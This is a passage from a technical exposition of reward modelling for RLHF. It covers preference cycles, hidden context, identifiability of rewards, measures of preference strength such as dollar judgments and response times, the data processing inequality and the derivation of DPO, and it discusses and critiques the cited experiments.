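Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four models on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with new labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
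|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but beat both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and cover the test pairs less well. This supports the theory, but there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite being lower on both measures. The connectivity figures also look rough. A dataset's connectivity to its own distribution is 1 by definition, yet the figure for UltraFeedback is below 0.001. Either its training and test pairs differ in some important way or the estimate is unreliable with thousands of features.

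### What a single score leaves out

Raters who are each consistent can together produce labels that no reward fits. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A reward would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The odds around the loop multiply to 8 instead of 1. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) constructs a cycle with the same structure to show that a population can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do.

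If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is 67% to 33%. The scores would also be equal if raters had chosen by tossing a coin. The labels would differ between these two situations but the fitted reward would not, so in this case the reward has lost information that the labels contain.

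The outcome also depends on which responses the three raters see, even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose developers form pairs by sampling responses at random, drawing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The best fit now ranks C highest, with A 0.17 below it and B another 0.17 below A. C benefits because it is compared most often with A, and raters usually prefer C to A. If the dataset has no comparisons between A and C, the fit ranks A highest and predicts that raters prefer A to C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

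Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent the preferences exactly, some change in how often each response is sampled will change the fitted gaps. This matters for two-stage training because the policy's responses change as it learns, so the reward model may have to score a different mix of responses from the one it was fitted to.

Cycles are an extreme case of a more common problem, in which the labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. The three responses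 in the cycle tie because each wins half of its comparisons on average.

A Borda count can favour a response that does more harm than good. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes the 80% who don't need it worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. Including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but only 20% of the labels favour it, so the reward model scores it 1.4 lower than leaving it out. The labels would be the same if the low-income students gained only 1 unit each.

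Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count isn't always misleading. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the fitted scores generally rank responses by their average benefit. They also warn that a rule that gives more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it might cater to a few people with extreme views.

Their main experiment shows that labels can contain some information about hidden context that a single score averages away. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.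 A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built an alternative model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. They trained it on the same mixed labels, without information about which standard the raters had applied. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, one version ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Predicting a range did not help on its own, because ranking by the average of the range put the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time.

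Other disagreements cannot be detected from pooled comparisons. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, so that everyone puts B in the middle. Or half may rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so that everyone puts A in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise preferences alone are not enough.

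Raters may also decline to choose because each response is better in a different way. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a separate label. Their model scores each option separately on each objective. If one way of driving is 3 units faster and 3 units less safe than another, a single total would make them equal, while their model makes "incomparable" more likely as the conflict between the two objectives grows. However, they prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats such conflicts sensibly has a convex loss (one without false minima) in the differences between scores, so fitting their model is less dependable than fitting a Bradley–Terry reward.

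### Models that compare two responses directly

A preference model can represent cycles if it doesn't have to assign a score to each response. Munos and colleagues train a model that reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that a rater would choose one over the other. It can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For nine responses, it can represent a separate probability for each of the 36 pairs, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward determines all 36 from eight independent score differences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the comparison reduces to a difference between two scores.

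Because of this extra freedom, a pairwise model trained on the 73% and the 88% need not predict 95% for A against C, though it may still generalise from similar pairs. Researchers have looked for intermediate forms of model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that a ranking can express and a cyclic part. It builds on Zhang and colleagues' 2025 General Preference Model, which can represent cycles while guaranteeing that swapping the two responses reverses the preference.

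Without scores, developers also need a new definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's responses. For the cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave C. Under reward maximisation, by contrast, if label noise gives one of these responses a slightly higher score, a policy trained without a KL penalty will give that response every time.

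Munos and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best policy beat a policy from ordinary two-stage training in 59.8% of comparisons. But the result depended heavily on what the policy was trained against. A policy trained against its own current responses won only 48.9%, and one trained against the original model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either approach is superior, since the quality of the preference model and the reward model also affects the outcome.

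In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison, though on simulated control tasks rather than language models. Their method has an agent attempt a task several times and rewards each attempt by its share of wins against other recent attempts. They compared this with training a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same kind of feedback and updating it throughout. When the combined preferences of three groups of simulated raters formed a cycle, their method learned almost exactly the right mixture of options, while the agent with the reward model typically settled on a single option.

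When the feedback followed a true reward without errors, Swamy and colleagues' method did as well as the reward model or better. After they reversed some of the labels at random, it matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They had expected this, because a reward model averages over many labels, which cancels out some of the errors, while their method used each noisy comparison directly. A learned preference model would also average over labels, but they leave open whether it would close the gap.

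## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the reward

Even unlimited labels may not determine the true reward, because two different rewards can lead raters to make the same choices. This isn't always a problem, since picking the best of three responses only requires knowing which one ranks first, not how far ahead it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what each common kind of data cannot determine about the reward, and when that matters.

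### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function f that takes the true reward as input and outputs everything the source would produce with unlimited data. If two rewards have the same output, no amount of data from this source can distinguish them. The function therefore sorts rewards into groups with the same output, and a learner can at best find the group that contains the true reward.

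They describe the intended use of the reward as another function, g, which might take a reward and return the best policy for it. A learner can safely pick any reward from the group if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂

Potential shaping is the best-known change to a reward that passes this test when the goal is to find the best policy. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

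R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Along any path these gains and losses cancel, except at the two ends. On an endless path the discount shrinks the final term to nothing, so the total reward changes only by −Φ of the starting state.

Suppose the agent that moves between a kitchen and a study, with γ = 0.9, earns 1 for every step that ends in the study and 0 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Suppose also that the study has a potential of 10 and the kitchen has a potential of 0.

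| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to study | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in the study | 1 | 0 |
| Study to kitchen | 0 | −10 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns a small reward for every step it spends in the study under the original reward, while under the shaped version it earns a single large reward on entering and loses the same amount on leaving. An agent that starts in the kitchen, crosses to the study and stays there earns 10 in total under both, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent starts in the study, every course of action is worth 10 less under the shaped reward, so the best one is still to stay.

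### What unlimited data would determine

Skalse and colleagues apply their test to agents that act over many steps. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of a run. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to total rewards, with a known reliability β. "Perfect" comparisons always favour the option with the higher total.

| Source of unlimited data | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
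|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Behaviour of an agent that picks better actions more often | Potential shaping, and shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only changes to steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes to steps that the agent can never reach |
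| Perfect comparisons of fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes to impossible steps and, in some environments, much more |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | Everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories miss, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and possibly more |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal so much because they can include a comparison between a single step and an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so the odds of choosing the step give its reward. Raters of language models only compare complete responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to that prompt changes none of their choices. This ambiguity is harmless because a policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it has received.

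An analyst can sometimes use a reward without knowing which one in the group is true. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that if an agent follows the maximum-entropy model, the logarithms of its action probabilities are one of the rewards that fit. For the agent that picks A, B and C with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, these logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 2.41 subtracted from each. Every reward in the group gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so any of them can be used to compare policies in that environment. To single out one reward, the analyst must add a convention, such as that doing nothing earns zero.

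All of these results assume that the rule that turns rewards into choices is known, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

### How mistakes reveal the size of a gap

Perfect comparisons reveal less about the reward than noisy ones. A rater who never makes a mistake always chooses the better response, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 3, so the choices contain only ordinal information (which response is better). A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses the better response 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so how often they choose it also gives cardinal information (how much better it is).

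Suppose three responses have rewards of either (0, 1, 10) or (0, 9, 10). The order is the same, so a perfect rater would give the same labels in both cases. But a coin flip between the worst and best responses is worth 5 on average, which is better than the middle response in the first case and worse in the second. An agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes often faces choices like this, and Skalse and colleagues note that perfect comparisons may not be enough to find its best policy.

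Cardinal information also matters for a language model, even though it can choose its response outright, because of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the probability and β is 5, the best policy for rewards of (0, 1, 10) gives the middle response 13% and the top one 77%, while for (0, 9, 10) it gives them 42% and 51%.

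Noisy labels would easily distinguish the two cases. With rewards of (0, 1, 10), raters choose the middle response over the worst 73% of the time, and with (0, 9, 10) they almost always do. A gap of 9 is much harder to measure, because a rater makes a mistake only about once in 8,100 comparisons. A few hundred labels would all agree and could not show whether the gap was 9 or 20.

The result also depends on what kind of mistakes raters make. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal gaps in reward. If raters chose the worse response 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the labels would again show only the order. Real mistakes may not be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency, biased in one direction, in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators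 reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Even when the formula is right, the data give each reward gap only in units of the raters' noise, because the formula uses only the product of reward and reliability. This is harmless if the noise is the same everywhere, but it matters if raters are more reliable about some kinds of question than others.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

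An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be serious in another, as with the driver and the closed bridge. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that ends at the customer's door half the time and in a flower bed the other half. Its behaviour depends only on the shortcut's average reward. If that average is 2, the door and the flower bed could be worth 4 and 0, or 1,002 and −998, and the robot would act the same way.

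If the path is then repaired so that the robot reaches the door 60% of the time, the average becomes 2.4 for the first pair of rewards and 202 for the second. Other pairs that fit the original behaviour would give −200 or any other number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a source gives the same data when reward is shifted between an action's outcomes, the learned reward can give any average to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, not only on the state and the action.

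Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because the rater sees where the robot ended up. A rater who compares a delivery to the door with a crash into the flower bed reveals the difference between their rewards. But if the new environment allows steps that were impossible in the old one, none of these sources provides information about the rewards for those steps. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining sources with different ambiguities and collecting data in several environments.

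### Do real labels show how strong a preference is?

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. Their main theorem is that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the feasible model that the developer likes best.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better medical advice and the other writes the better birthday message. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the message. Their labels are identical, so any method that uses only the labels must pick the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

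The theorem assumes that the labeler always picks the better response. If labels followed the Bradley–Terry model instead, the developer who cared more about medical advice would make fewer mistakes on that prompt, and with enough labels the two datasets would differ. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary preference training must fail. Whether it fails depends on whether real labelers make fewer mistakes when they care more.

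Whitfill and Slocum's best reason for doubting this is that a difference can be obvious without being important. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a glaring spelling mistake over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign a large reward gap to both pairs. In effect, the unit of reward is different for the two prompts. Multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by a constant, unlike adding one, affects which prompts a model should get right when it cannot get all of them right.

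They also point out that most datasets contain only one label per pair, and nobody can estimate a percentage from a single choice. This objection is weaker, because a reward model pools similar pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs have one label each, and the main difference within each pair is that one response cites a source. If raters choose that response 730 times, the model can learn a reward gap of about 1. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that standard training relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn how strong preferences are.

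Pooling works only if the model groups the right pairs together. The same 73% would result if raters chose the citation 96% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. The true reward gaps would then be about 3.2 and 0, but a model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of pair would estimate 1 for both.

### Judgments in dollars

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers directly how strongly they prefer one response to another. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses, stating the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. The researchers divided each labeller's figures by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. The labellers reported that labelling this way took about 6–10% longer than ordinary labelling.

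Some of the judgments make obvious sense. In an example with a high value, 6.34, the prompt asked about common data structures and the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In one with a low value, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family". But only one labeller judged each training pair, and on a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO on the direction of each preference, and another with a variant, CDPO, which fits the difference in implicit reward between two responses to the stated dollar amount. On held-out pairs, the squared error between these differences and the stated amounts was 55.92% lower for CDPO than for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the dollar judgments contain information about preference strength that the Bradley–Terry model does not recover from ordinary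 labels.

The comparison favours CDPO, because CDPO is trained to minimise this same error in the same units. Nothing in DPO's training makes its predicted differences match the scale of the stated amounts. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry models give, but this doesn't make the test fair. Suppose DPO's predicted differences were as large on average as the stated amounts but unrelated to them. A model that predicted a difference of zero for every pair would then have 50% less error than DPO, despite containing no information about strength. A fairer test would first multiply DPO's predictions by the best-fitting constant, but Whitfill and Slocum report no such adjustment.

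This possibility is realistic, because in their main training experiment DPO's implicit reward ranked only 51.1% of held-out pairs correctly. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by correlating the true absolute reward gaps between pairs of responses with the predicted ones. Multiplying every prediction by 10 doesn't change this correlation.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than the logistic curve. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise in judgments of a single pair. It doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another, so a histogram of amounts for thousands of different pairs is a weak test of the model.

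A smaller experiment is more convincing because it tests the trade-off in the theorem. Labellers judged individual prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. In 401 cases, CDPO favoured the labeller's choice 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16 (both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent). One reason for caution is that Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions and expanded one that had shown promise.

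They then trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on the real judgments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

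We would expect this pattern if CDPO gave up some accuracy on style to do better where more was at stake. But neither model learned to rank pairs much better than chance, and the results changed a lot with the strength of the KL penalty, β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. With β at 0.25, both ranked only 34.0% correctly. Whitfill and Slocum found a clearer advantage for CDPO in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact reward gaps. There, CDPO's average reward was about 50% higher than DPO's. This shows that accurate preference strengths would be valuable, but the simulation didn't test whether people can provide them.

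### Ratings and graded preferences

An easier option is to ask people roughly how much better one response is than the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators rate the helpfulness of both responses in each pair on a five-point scale, then mark one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The graded preferences were largely consistent with the differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90.

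When two responses had the same rating, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can reveal differences too small for a five-point scale. But annotators often disagreed about how strong a preference was. Their agreement on the raw grades was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner, which also removed many of the close calls.

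They used the data to train reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better response higher.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a required margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Predicting helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
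| Predicting ratings, then Bradley–Terry with the loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The margin method subtracts the grade (1 to 3) from the score gap before calculating the loss. This treats one step on the annotators' scale as one unit of reward, but there is no reason the two should be equal. Multiplying the loss by the grade instead is like counting a "much better" label three times. This assumes less about units and worked better.

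A three-step scale is still too coarse for some trade-offs. In the admissions chatbot example, including the Pell Grant information was 20 units better for those it helped and only 1 unit worse for the others, but with ordinary labels, including it scored 1.4 lower than leaving it out. If the labels were weighted in proportion to these strengths, including it would score 1.6 higher. With weights of 1 and 3, the widest gap that Wang and colleagues' scale allows, it would still score 0.3 lower.

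Knowing how strong preferences are can also improve a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B. This implies that B is better than C, even without a direct comparison. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the stronger ones. It uses only the order of the strengths, so they don't have to be measured in any unit. It can also sort each rater's comparisons separately, so raters don't all have to mean the same thing by "clearly better".

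They tested three measures of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Using agreement among the four raters improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training on direction alone. Stated strength improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response time did not help. Agreement is an estimate of the choice rate for a pair, which reveals reward gaps according to Skalse and colleagues' analysis. The most useful measure of strength therefore requires several labels per pair, which most datasets don't have.

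### Response times

Response times should help reveal the reward, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the running total reaches one of two limits, one for each option. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap r. The limit it reaches first determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there is the response time.

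If the limits are at 1 and −1, and Y is 1 when the person chooses the first option and −1 otherwise, the averages are

E[Y] = tanh(r) and E[T] = tanh(r)/r, so r = E[Y]/E[T]

Here T is the response time and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. Without the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap doubled. Increasing the gap from 3 to 6 halves the average response time, from 0.33 to 0.17 units, but barely changes the choices, because a person already chooses the better option 99.8% of the time at a gap of 3.

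*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that a reward model's error can grow exponentially with the size of the true rewards when it learns from choices alone, but grows far more slowly when it also learns from response times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times help most when preferences are strong. Sawarni and colleagues also tested their method on about 500,000 pairs of images, but they generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the experiment shows that the method works if people behave as that model assumes.

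Response times could also help when raters disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) considers anonymous raters who each make a single choice. It weights each vote by response time, with fast choices counting for more, so that the weighted average equals the population's average preference. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students would decide very quickly, so their votes would count for more and the estimate would approach the true average benefit of 3.2 units.

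This requires all raters to be equally cautious, meaning they need the same amount of evidence before they decide. Otherwise a hasty person looks like one with strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate the shared level of caution from the response times themselves. Their method did better than one using only choices, both on synthetic data and on real choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly shows that models that adapt to a new person from a few examples in the prompt cannot always recover that person's reward from choices alone, but can when response times are included.

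Choosing between two long answers is messier than choosing between two payments, because much of the time goes into reading. Echenique and colleagues write that standard datasets for language models don't record response times. MultiPref does, but the times didn't help there. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the raters also had to grade and justify their preferences, which made the times longer and harder to interpret. When Kaufmann and colleagues used simulated times, their method needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry training to reach the same performance.

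### Anchors for the scale

When a vote splits evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of zero, whether the two responses are equally good or people disagree sharply about one of them. A Gaussian reward model tries to separate these cases by giving each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much opinions of it vary. The probability that a rater prefers the first response is then

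Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal curve instead of a potential. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every r and every s leaves all of these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show how large the disagreement is.

Their solution is to ask people whether each response is better than two fixed standards, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good", with rewards set to 0 and 1. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, then under a normal curve its reward has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two anchors provide two equations for each response, which are enough to determine both its average and its standard deviation.

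Fang and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref. Accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry training, 73.2% for a Gaussian model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% for the versions with anchors. Anchors helped less consistently on another benchmark, PPE-P, where one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. In best-of-n sampling with the anchored models, penalizing responses with a high standard deviation led to better choices.

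Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels in these experiments from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from people. The anchored models therefore learned from another model's labels for each response as well as from human preferences. This extra information could account for much of their higher accuracy, even if fixing the scale contributed little.

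## Why a learned reward cannot contain more information than its data

Dollar amounts, response times and anchors can improve a reward model because they are new evidence about what people want. Fitting a reward model to ordinary labels adds no such evidence, however good the fitting method is. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise.

### The data processing inequality

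The theorem is about mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, the uncertainty about A in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. If A and B are independent, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Two-stage training forms a chain:

true reward r* → labels → learned reward r̂ → policy

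Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Raters produce the labels, the fitting procedure sees the labels but not r*, and the policy learns from r̂. Suppose for now that the other ingredients of training, such as the random starting weights, are unrelated to what raters want. The inequality is then

I(r*; policy) ≤ I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(r*; labels)

The proof counts the information that the labels and r̂ jointly provide about r*, in two different orders:

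I(r*; labels) + I(r*; r̂ | labels) = I(r*; r̂) + I(r*; labels | r̂)

The second term on the left is the information r̂ adds about r* once the labels are known. It is zero because anyone with the labels could run the fitting procedure themselves. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so r̂ contains at most as much information about r* as the labels do. The same argument, applied to the next step in the chain, shows that the policy contains at most as much information about r* as r̂ does.

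The last term is also the exact amount of information that fitting loses. If raters split 16 to 6 on a pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. A split of 160 to 60 gives the same gap but is much stronger evidence that the first response is better. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell these cases apart.

Responses sampled from the policy during reinforcement learning add no information either, because their scores come from r̂. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues point out that a developer with r̂ and enough computing power could find the best policy without sampling any responses.

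### How much one label is worth

Suppose two responses differ in reward by exactly 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Finding out which is better is worth 1 bit. A rater picks the better response 73% of the time, so after one label there is a 73% chance that the chosen response is the better one. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.73 log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.84 bits

The label therefore carried about 0.16 bits of information. It would have carried 0.72 bits if the gap had been 3, and less than 0.002 bits if the gap had been 0.1, because raters choose almost at random between such similar responses.

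A label from a second rater would raise the total from 0.16 to 0.29 bits, and labels from a thousand raters would bring it very close to 1 bit. If developers instead fit a reward model to the first label and used it to generate a thousand more, the total would stay at 0.16 bits, because all of these labels would derive from one human choice.

### What the pretrained model adds

In practice the starting weights are not random. The pretrained language model behind a reward model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, which includes reviews, advice and arguments about what makes an answer good. Its weights contain information about r* before any rater has labelled anything. A reward model fitted to 100 labels can therefore contain far more information about r* than the 100 labels do, and the correct limit is

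I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(r*; labels and pretrained weights)

A policy trained directly on the labels has the same limit, because it also comes from the labels and a pretrained model. Swamy and colleagues note that developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and their own experiments did the same. In that case, pretraining gives neither method an advantage in principle.

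Two-stage training does gain an advantage if the reward model has a source of information that the policy lacks, such as a larger pretrained model or extra labels. It can also use prompts that have no labels. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, two-stage training used Reddit posts that DPO did not. Such prompts add information about what people ask, but not about which answers they prefer.

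### How DPO turns a policy into a reward

The inequality sets the same upper limit for both methods, but they could still retain different amounts of information within that limit. Comparing them more closely requires the mathematics behind DPO, which Lambert works through line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

For one prompt x, both methods aim for the policy π that maximises the average, over its own responses y, of

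r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is the reference policy and the second term is the KL penalty. Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β = ln(π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)])

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets if the bracketed values added up to 1 over all responses. They generally don't, but dividing them by their sum Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*:

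π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(x), where Z(x) does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve it for the reward:

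r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β ln(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β ln(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and fits that policy to the labels by maximum likelihood, so there is no need to calculate Z(x).

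Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.5. The bracketed values are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, which add up to Z = 4.19. The best policy therefore gives the better response a probability of 3.69/4.19, or about 88%.

Working back from the policy, the implicit rewards are 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.28 and 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5) = −0.72. Each is 0.72 lower than the original reward, so the gap is still 1. The policy chooses the better response 88% of the time, while raters would choose it only 73% of the time. With β = 1 the policy would also choose it 73% of the time, and with β = 2 it would do so 62% of the time.

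The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from its value under the reference policy, not how high that probability is. If the reference policy had given the better response only 10%, the best policy would give it 45%. The worse response would still be more likely, but the implicit reward would rank the two correctly, with the same gap of 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so it doesn't affect which one is preferred.

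### When both methods give the same policy

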